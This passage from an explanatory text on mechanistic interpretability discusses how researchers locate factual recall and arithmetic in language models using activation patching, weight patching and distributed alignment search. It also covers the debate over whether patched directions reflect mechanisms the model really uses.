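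States in a real model never match this neatly, because they carry many other properties of the subject. One way to check for these properties is to ask a second question. The Space Needle and Pike Place Market are both in Seattle, but the first opened in 1962 and the second in 1907. If moving a state from a prompt about one to a prompt about the other changes the year but not the city, the state holds more than the city. Any state at the subject's last token that is enough to answer both questions must hold more than the city, because the model computes that state before processing the question.

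Differences between subjects also add noise. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports this problem when the source prompt is about a different person with the same attribute. Its solution is to patch between two models that started from the same weights and were trained on biographies of the same people. The only difference is that one model was also trained on contradictory biographies.

Another control is to take the state from a prompt with a different answer. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives an example with Qwen2.5-1.5B. After learning facts about countries from plain statements, the model gave the right answer about 60% of the time in a list format. Replacing the state at the answer position with one from a statement of the same fact raised accuracy to over 99% in each of the first seven layers.

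A state from a different fact worked just as well. Even a state from "The weather today is" raised the figure to about 99% or more, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. So the patched state must have prepared the later layers to retrieve the fact rather than carrying the fact itself.

These tests still depend on the choice of subjects. The Space Needle and Pike Place Market are also in the same state and country, so a component that identifies only the region would treat them alike. Ruling this out requires several sets of subjects.

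### Inspecting the weights

The most direct test is to examine what a component's weights do to its input. This is fairly easy for an attention head, because once the attention weights are set, the head only multiplies its input by two fixed matrices.

Wang and colleagues took the states at name tokens after the first MLP layer, multiplied them by a head's matrices, and converted the results to token scores. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L9H9, one of the three, therefore passes a name on, and which name it passes on depends on where it attends.

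This calculation assumes that the head attends fully to the name and does not test where it actually attends. An MLP layer is harder to examine because it is nonlinear, so no single matrix describes what it does. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a component may write the answer in a form that later layers still have to convert into a word.

### Three steps of factual recall

In Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall, MLP layers look up the properties of the subject and attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. Hase and colleagues interpret the same tracing results as showing only where information is carried. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies factual recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 statements for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model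 completes with "Apple". The paper describes recall in three steps.

The early MLP layers add many properties of the subject to the state at its last token. Geva and colleagues converted this state into token scores and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

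Words such as "is owned by" express the relation, which specifies the property of the subject that the model has to supply. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to these words, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect occurred when they blocked later layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before the critical information about the subject.

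In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of the statements, meaning that the top token of its output at the last position was the model's final answer. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the rate for attention layers to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's states with versions from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete, lowered it by up to half.

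The attention heads in this last step do not simply copy the top token from the subject's state. When extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in that state, but first in the attention output. Geva and colleagues also inspected the heads' weights. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's matrices, applied to a token of the subject, ranked the answer among the top ten results.

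This is good evidence that some heads do their own lookup. It is less clear what happens in most cases, where the weights test found no such mapping. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a rank of 1,000 is still in the top 2%. The MLP layers may already have retrieved the answer, leaving the heads to select it from among the subject's other properties. The weights test could also have missed some mappings, because it used the subject's token embeddings rather than the enriched states that the heads receive.

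### Later evidence on factual recall

The relation specifies which property to extract, but it also contributes to the answer directly. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, whatever the subject. Patching the strongest of these heads did not lower performance on average, which fits with their ignoring the subject. A map made by swapping subjects would not show these heads, even though they add to the right answer's score. Preliminary results suggest that the subject affects such heads more in larger models.

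The balance between attention and MLP layers may also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models from four families. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had the main effect at the subject's last token. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect.

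Their follow-up tests gave conflicting evidence about what this means. When they restored clean states in Qwen-2.5-1.5B but kept the output of the most influential attention layer corrupted, the effect fell by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% for the corresponding MLP layer. They suspected that information was bypassing the attention layer. When they instead set five consecutive attention layers to zero, the model's predictions became much less relevant to the subject. They concluded that Qwen models store a substantial share of facts in early attention.

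*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar conflict in GPT-J but drew the opposite conclusion, that early attention is not an important step in recalling the fact. That also seems the safer reading of Choe and colleagues' results. Early attention also has to combine the tokens of a name, such as "Need" and "le", so disabling it would harm recall even if the fact were stored in an MLP layer.

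Nief and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping weights. They trained four models further (fine-tuned them) on 1,000 invented facts about which actors appeared together in a film. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else instead gave almost no correct answers. In Gemma and Llama 3, the last token alone was sometimes enough, even though the original weights, which did not contain the new fact, had processed the actor's name. A model can therefore look up a fact at the last position without enriching the subject first. This worked much less well in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

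To locate the lookup at the last position, Nief and colleagues used the fact that a model trained on "A starred with B" does not learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on both directions and another on only one, so both learned the sentence format but only the first learned the facts in the direction tested. They then moved individual components from the first model to the second. Moving the attention output matrices and the MLP layers recovered most of the difference between the models, even when they moved only those in the last quarter of the layers.

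Geva and colleagues instead found attention more important than MLP layers for extraction. Both results could be right, since the last-token route was strong mainly in newer models, and Nief and colleagues studied new facts in artificial sentences. When they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two positions mattered, but neither was as effective alone.

### Patching weights instead of activations

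Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use a similar swap to rank individual attention heads and neurons. They give a base model and a fine-tuned version of it the same input, and copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Earlier components keep their base weights, so any improvement must come from the copied weights. Copying an activation instead would also include the effects of the fine-tuned model's earlier layers.

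Suppose the base version of the three-part chain places the Space Needle in Rome, and fine-tuning corrects only the lookup. Moving any one part's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model changes the answer to "Seattle", so each part scores 1.0. Moving a part's weights instead changes the answer only for the lookup. The copier and booster score 0 because their weights are the same in both models.

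Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, using six kinds of instruction, such as answering in capital letters or avoiding commas. An instruction affects the whole response, so the score of a single next token would be a poor measure. They instead took the average difference between the fine-tuned model's states with and without the instruction. For each model they then measured F, the similarity of its state to this direction at one chosen layer and position. The effect of a component c is:

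E(c) = average over prompts of [F(base model with c's fine-tuned weights) − F(base model)] / [F(fine-tuned model) − F(base model)]

A score of 0 means the new weights made no difference, and a score of 1 means they closed the whole gap between the models. Testing every neuron exactly in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days of computing time. A gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method, compared with 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model. The estimate is therefore best for finding candidates to test exactly.

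The researchers compared this with activation patching between the same two models, also on a fixed input. For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons highest. Weight Patching favoured neurons in the early layers, and the two lists overlapped little.

Further tests suggested that the lists contain parts with different roles. Disabling a few of the top heads from activation patching badly hurt performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Disabling the top early neurons from Weight Patching also hurt performance, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons are the source of the instruction signal, while the middle heads gather it and route it onwards.

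They also traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these neurons overlapped with the Weight Patching list by 35% on average. This supports their account only modestly. Both lists depend on how fine-tuning changed each neuron's weights, so some overlap could arise even if the neurons did not supply those heads.

### Using the scores to merge models

The scores can be used in model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of the same base model into one. The simplest method is to average their weight changes. Sun and colleagues instead weighted each version's changes to a component in proportion to that version's Weight Patching score for the component. They merged versions of Llama-2-13B specialised in code, instructions and mathematics, and tested the results on six benchmarks. The table gives the average benchmark scores.

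| Merged versions | Equal averaging | Best earlier method | Weight Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code + instructions | 34.05 | 34.53 | 37.75 |
| Code + mathematics | 29.79 | 33.74 | 33.16 |
| Instructions + mathematics | 34.61 | 36.74 | 37.65 |
| All three | 33.41 | 36.99 | 37.79 |

The Weight Patching merge scored 3.0 to 4.4 points higher than equal averaging. Compared with the best earlier method, it scored between 0.6 points lower and 3.2 points higher. All of its wins over earlier methods came from the instruction-following benchmark. On the other five benchmarks taken together, it did slightly worse than the best earlier method in each of those three combinations.

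The scores therefore help preserve instruction following. But the comparison doesn't include a merge guided by activation patching scores, so it doesn't test whether the benefit came from finding the source rather than any important component. In a separate experiment that bears on this more directly, Sun and colleagues moved only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model. Those chosen by Weight Patching consistently recovered more instruction following than those chosen by activation patching.

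### What "source" means in Weight Patching

Weight Patching finds the source of the *difference* between two models, which may not be the source of the behaviour. Suppose the base version of the chain has a correct lookup but a broken copier, and fine-tuning repairs the copier. The copier would then score 1.0 and the lookup 0, although the lookup contains the fact. In a real model, fine-tuning might likewise activate an ability the base model already had, and the parts that activate it would get the highest scores.

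The result also depends on the size of the parts the researcher swaps. Sun and colleagues swapped single heads and neurons, and they call the parts they found candidate sources at that level of detail, not final origins. For attention heads, they swapped only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the key and value weights. If fine-tuning changed those shared weights, the change would not appear in any head's score.

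## Checking that a located direction is one the model uses

Attention heads and neurons are not the smallest things a researcher can patch. Models seem to represent many properties as directions in activation space that cut across individual neurons, so researchers also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation vector alone. If a is the vector from run A, b is the vector from run B, and v is a direction of length 1, patching B with A's value along v gives:

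patched b = b + (v·a − v·b) v

Here v·a measures how far a extends along v, so the patched vector matches a along v and matches b in every direction perpendicular to v.

Researchers often find a direction by optimization. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses gradient descent to find the direction where patching best produces the intended output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can produce the intended output through a direction the model does not normally use.

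### How the patch can mislead

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. Run A gives (1, 0) and run B gives (−1, 0). A researcher patches B with A's value along v = (1, 1)/√2:

1. The value along v is 1/√2 in run A and −1/√2 in run B, a difference of √2.
2. Multiplying √2 by v gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to B's activation gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change it either, because later layers don't use the first coordinate and the second has the same value in both runs.

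Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. When the two activations differ in the disconnected coordinate, the patch changes the dormant coordinate. They proved that this effect is largest when the patched direction mixes the two equally, as in this example.

Many such mixtures are possible in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix turns their values into a vector of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

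Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the layer does nothing for the task. The layer receives the information the components pass, so its neurons vary with it. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, including the one the later component reads. DAS only has to combine a direction in the layer that varies with the information and one that changes what the later component reads.

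### A misleading direction and a sound one

They tested this on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The signal that the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass to the name movers depends mainly on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They paired prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John…" and "Then, John and Mary…". Moving the position signal from one prompt to the other should make the name movers choose the wrong name.

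They ran DAS at the last token, once on the neurons of MLP layer 8 and once on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested the directions on a sentence template, names, objects and places that they had not used in training. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

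| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP results resemble the two-coordinate example. Patching along the direction removes almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP state slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappears without its ignored part, although that part has no effect by itself. Searching for 100 dimensions instead of one gives the same pattern. The effect is 62%, but it falls to 17% when the read and ignored parts are patched separately.

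They also ran DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the original one, so the patch's success seems to depend on the layer's position in the network rather than on what it has learned.

The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. Every part of the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so the paper defined the read part as what the three name movers use to compute where they attend. The direction calculated to most shift the name movers' attention between the two names had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. On ordinary prompts, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values along the DAS direction depending on the order of the names. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses the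 direction, because other experiments had already identified the components that write it and read it.

### The same pattern in factual recall

Makelov and colleagues also took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, covering eight relations. For each pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in the MLP neurons at the subject's last token. Patching along this direction often replaced one answer with the other. Patching only the part of the direction that later layers read, or the whole MLP state, almost never did. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part that later layers ignore and 0.4 with the part they read.

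These patches are closely related to rank-one fact edits, which make a small change to an MLP layer's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction, some rank-one edit gives the same MLP output at the patched token. They also approximated existing edits by interventions along a single direction. The match was close in layers 20 to 35, and removing the ignored part of the direction made the interventions stop working.

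They suggest this explains why, as Hase and colleagues found, edits can succeed in layers where the fact is apparently not stored. An edit is meant to change the model, so it may legitimately work through a dormant direction, but its success does not show that the layer stored the original fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good representation will usually have a part that later layers ignore, because the directions in which activations vary across inputs need not avoid those that the next matrix ignores. Ordinary patching of whole neurons also changes parts that later layers ignore. A patch whose effect weakens when the ignored part is removed may therefore still follow a direction that the model uses.

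Their example is a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Patching the third unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase, so the test makes the third unit look illusory even though it is the one that carries the signal.

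That figure comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. Its length is only about 0.45, while the patch formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, and the third unit passes the test. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this calculation the loss gets smaller.

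The toy network still supports the reply in another way. Makelov and colleagues constructed the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one, but its rescaled read part also gives 5, as does patching all three units. The tests therefore do not distinguish this direction from the third unit's. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if the hidden layer is described in rotated coordinates, the illusory direction plays the role of the third unit. Calling it illusory requires some independent reason to treat the original units as the network's real parts.

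Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of the John and Mary prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that measuring a patch by the fraction of the logit difference it removes can exaggerate its effect. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components normally share the position signal, so removing almost half of the logit difference through one of them is substantial.

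The criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and never tested on another, so it may be overfitted to that pair. With only two answers, DAS can also succeed by finding any direction that makes the model return the other prompt's answer. The John and Mary experiment avoids this problem because its test prompts were new.

The two groups agree on more than their exchange suggests. In Wu and colleagues' own search, patches in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for patches in the MLP neurons. They too concluded that the MLP neurons hold hardly any information about name position. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers, and that version keeps the word "illusion".

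Researchers still disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect when patched inside a component that otherwise seems uninvolved. The MLP layer might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel out, and the patch might separate them. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely, since it would have to occur in every MLP layer between the communicating components. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because random weights have no learned structure to reveal. Even if the signals do cancel, the patch does not show that the model relies on either of them for ordinary inputs.

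### Activations outside the usual range

In the two-coordinate example, the patch produced (0, 1), a state that occurred in neither run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are common. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

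They measured how far patched activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance needed to move one set of points onto another. The baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods they tried: DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into a small number of features).

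Patched activations can be far from natural ones without causing a problem if later layers ignore the difference, or if they use only a value's sign and the patch changes only its size. The distance matters when the patch activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A and the third unit is always 0 on natural inputs. They added the average difference between the classes' activations to the activations of two class B inputs. The network then put both in class A, so the patch appeared to work. It worked on one input through the first unit, which also responds to natural class A inputs, but on the other only through the third.

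A patch can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives class A when a context signal is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above that. On natural inputs, no signal value below 1 would trigger the third class.

A patch that works through an unusual pathway may be acceptable for showing that a direction can control the output, but not for showing that the model itself uses the direction.

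### Can distance identify the bad cases?

Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) tested whether successful patches work through the wrong mechanism by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they did not affect normal behaviour, but some patches activated them. If a successful patch stopped working when the researchers switched the pathways off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

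Distance from natural activations was a poor test of whether a patch used the model's own mechanism. For prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model has to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. Patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that did not. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while using the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

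Looking at later layers worked better. This test limits each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. Its score is how often it ranks a patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above one that succeeded through the right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

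DAS was particularly likely to find the planted pathways. When these pushed neurons out of range, they accounted for 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. The share was only 0.2–7% for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong. Optimization apparently finds whichever is easier, the planted pathway or the model's own signal, so a high success rate does not show which one it found.

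In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range. The patches were also in the residual stream, so the result provides little evidence about directions inside MLP layers, where Makelov and colleagues expect the problem.

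The one exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main direction in which activations vary. DAS still succeeded on 154 subject–verb agreement examples, and 49 of those successes depended on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates because they cannot confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway.

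### Checks to run

A researcher who has found a direction can run several checks before claiming that the model uses it.

1. *Patch the whole component.* Suspect the direction if it has a large effect and the whole component has little or none. Opposing signals in the component could also cause this, so follow it up with the next check.
2. *Split the direction.* Separate the part that later layers read from the part they ignore, rescale each to length 1, and patch them separately. For MLP neurons, the ignored part is whatever the output matrix turns into zero. For the residual stream, use the input matrices of the components thought to read the information. A large drop without the ignored part is a warning.
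3. *Test on new prompts.* Train on many pairs and test on new names, facts and sentence templates. Report how often the answer changes as well as the change in logit difference.
4. *Look at ordinary runs.* The part that later layers read should vary with the property even when nothing is patched. Identify which components write it and which ones use it.
5. *Search somewhere the information should not be.* Run the same optimization on a component with random weights, or on one that other experiments suggest is uninvolved. If it does equally well there, success at the chosen site is weak evidence.
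6. *Restrict the later neurons.* Limit them to their range in natural runs with the same answer and see whether the effect survives. If it does, an unusual combination of normal values could still be responsible.

Searching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, is also safer than searching inside an MLP layer, because nothing computed earlier at that position can bypass the patch. Liu and Chen instead changed the search itself, penalising DAS for pushing later MLP activations away from their natural patterns. They tested this on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. The penalty cut the share of successes that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also barred DAS from the directions the model really uses, the penalty made false successes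 less common, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

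## Getting from a location to an account of the computation

A direction can pass all of these checks while the computation around it remains unexplained. For example, a researcher might show that a language model holds the sum of two numbers in a certain layer and uses it to answer, without explaining how the model added them. An account of the computation has to name the variables the model represents, such as the two numbers, a carried digit or the sum, and the steps that compute some of these from others. It also has to predict correctly what will happen on inputs and interventions the researcher hasn't tried.

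Arithmetic is a useful test case because people know many ways to add two numbers, most of which fit in a few lines of code. Researchers also largely agree on where in a language model arithmetic happens.

### Where the addition happens

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-J between questions with different numbers. The large effects came from the first MLP layer at the numbers and, at the last token, from attention in layers 11–18 and MLP layers around layer 20.

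The researchers then changed the numbers but kept the result the same, for example by pairing "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" with "What is the sum of 14 and 18?". Like the swap from the Space Needle to Pike Place Market, this should remove the effect of any component that holds only the result. The effect of the late MLP layers fell sharply, and the largest MLP effects were now in layers 14–18 instead of layers 19–20. The pattern for attention hardly changed. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that the MLP layers there produce the result.

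This separates the components that carry information from those that compute, but it doesn't show how the computation works. A layer that looked up memorised sums could give the same maps as one that added digit by digit. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about this study, arguing that causal mediation analysis can't explain in detail how a model computes the final token.

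Decoding the located layers' outputs into words doesn't necessarily explain the computation either. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a model working on a task with three numbers, A, B and C. Disabling MLP layer 20 lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 73.7%, although the layer's output resembled neither the answer nor A + B, A + C or B + C. The output of MLP layer 31 resembled the answer more than that of any other MLP layer, but disabling it alone made little or no difference.

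### Testing a program against a rival

The usual method for going further is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues used in their example of a network that adds three numbers. The researcher treats the hypothesis as a small program and checks whether the network responds to swaps as the program would:

1. Write the program, with a name for each intermediate variable.
2. For each variable, find a place in the network that might hold it.
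3. Choose two inputs. Work out what the program would output on the first if this one variable took its value from the second.
4. Make the same swap in the network. The share of swaps that produce exactly the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.
5. Write a rival program that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs. Find swaps on which the two programs disagree, and run those.

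In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model represents the months as points on a circle, with December next to January, so a natural hypothesis is that it starts at August and moves six places round the circle to February. Another hypothesis is that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

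Rotating the circle and adding the numbers both lead to "February", but only addition represents the number 14 along the way. To test which method the model used, the researchers moved the state that holds the result from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The output should be a month or perhaps 2 if the model had rotated the circle, and 14 if it had added. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never gave a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

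The reverse swap worked too. When the researchers moved the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model converted 14 to "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. For weekdays and hours, at least 40% of these swaps gave the predicted answer.

They located the addition by searching for each variable separately with distributed alignment search. Just before MLP layer 18, at the last token, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy. Just after that layer, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result instead. They could not reliably find the circle of months at this position until layers 22–25, which is further evidence against rotation.

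This kind of search can find directions that the model does not normally use. The swaps between tasks make that less likely here, because the researchers trained the directions on each task separately. A direction that only forced the right month would be unlikely to produce the number 14 from a month question.

The program also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "What is twenty months after October?". When Feucht and colleagues moved the result from questions Llama had answered wrongly into addition prompts, the correct sum (here, 30) appeared in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

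Step 5 matters because two different programs can both fit the data well. Researchers have found two algorithms in small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a modulus p, each algorithm gives c a score:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here k sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that formulas designed for either algorithm explained 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. A good fit would therefore not show which algorithm a network uses.

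The Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in how the right answer's score depends on the inputs a and b. With p = 31 and k = 1, Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. Pizza gives it 1 when a and b are equal, but only about 0.05 when they are 15 apart. A researcher can tell the algorithms apart by comparing the right answer's score across input pairs with different gaps between a and b.

### Addition by many simple rules

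For ordinary addition in large models, the accounts differ more. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a "bag of heuristics". They first used patching, mainly in Llama-3-8B, to find a circuit that kept 96% of the model's performance when they set everything outside it to average values. In the circuit's middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

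Many of these neurons follow simple rules. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder or to the size of one of the inputs. Each neuron has a small effect on the scores, and together they raise the score of the right answer, 158, the most.

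The researchers listed several types of rule and assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with those the rule covers. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one type. This might only show that the types are broad, so the more important evidence comes from disabling neurons:

- *By rule.* Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts covered by the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less.
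- *By prompt.* The researchers used only a prompt's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons it would need. Disabling those neurons did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

The second experiment tests a prediction about a new intervention, and an account of the computation should make such predictions. The account explains the model's mistakes less well. If the model fails because too few rules apply, the prompts it answers wrongly should match fewer neurons than those it answers correctly, but on average they matched more. The neurons did give slightly less total support to the right answer on the prompts it got wrong. That is a weak explanation, because getting an answer wrong almost means giving the right answer too little support.

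### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a approximately as a mixture of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every T numbers. The circles and the straight line for a together form a generalised helix, a shape like a coiled spring.

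Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For 7 + 5, the angles on the circle with T = 10 are 252° and 180°. Their sum is 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 25.2° and 18°, and their sum is 43.2°, the position of 12.

The model needs several circles because neighbouring answers are close together on a circle with a long period. In the example, 12 and 13 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with T = 100, but 36° apart on the one with T = 10. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a small transformer that does modular addition, where the numbers next to the right answer also get high scores on any one circle.

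To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched in the helix's approximation of a number's state instead of the real state. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state. An approximation of the same size based on the directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.13, and one based on powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect.

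At the last token, the outputs of MLP layers 14–18 increasingly matched a helix for a + b and affected the answer mostly through later layers, while layers 19–27 affected it more directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that layers 14–18 build the sum and layers 19–27 read it. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with values from a helix-based formula preserved about 75% of their performance.

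The step in the middle is still missing. The researchers suspect that the model uses identities such as this one, where x and y are the angles for the two numbers:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" could not find where a model rotates the helices for a and b to produce the helix for a + b. The paper has good evidence for the helices before and after the addition, but the operation that connects them is a hypothesis. It also says that rotation may be one of several methods that models use together. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than an approximation based on principal components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

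### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. The evidence is easier to reconcile than these labels suggest, since a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 2 both follows a simple rule and responds to a position on the circle with T = 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some of their rules may rely on periodic features, and regard these as part of a larger mechanism.

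The accounts differ mainly on whether the model first represents the sum and then reads the answer from it. The rotation account requires this step. In the heuristic account, many neurons map a pattern in the inputs directly to a set of likely answers, although some write intermediate features for later layers.

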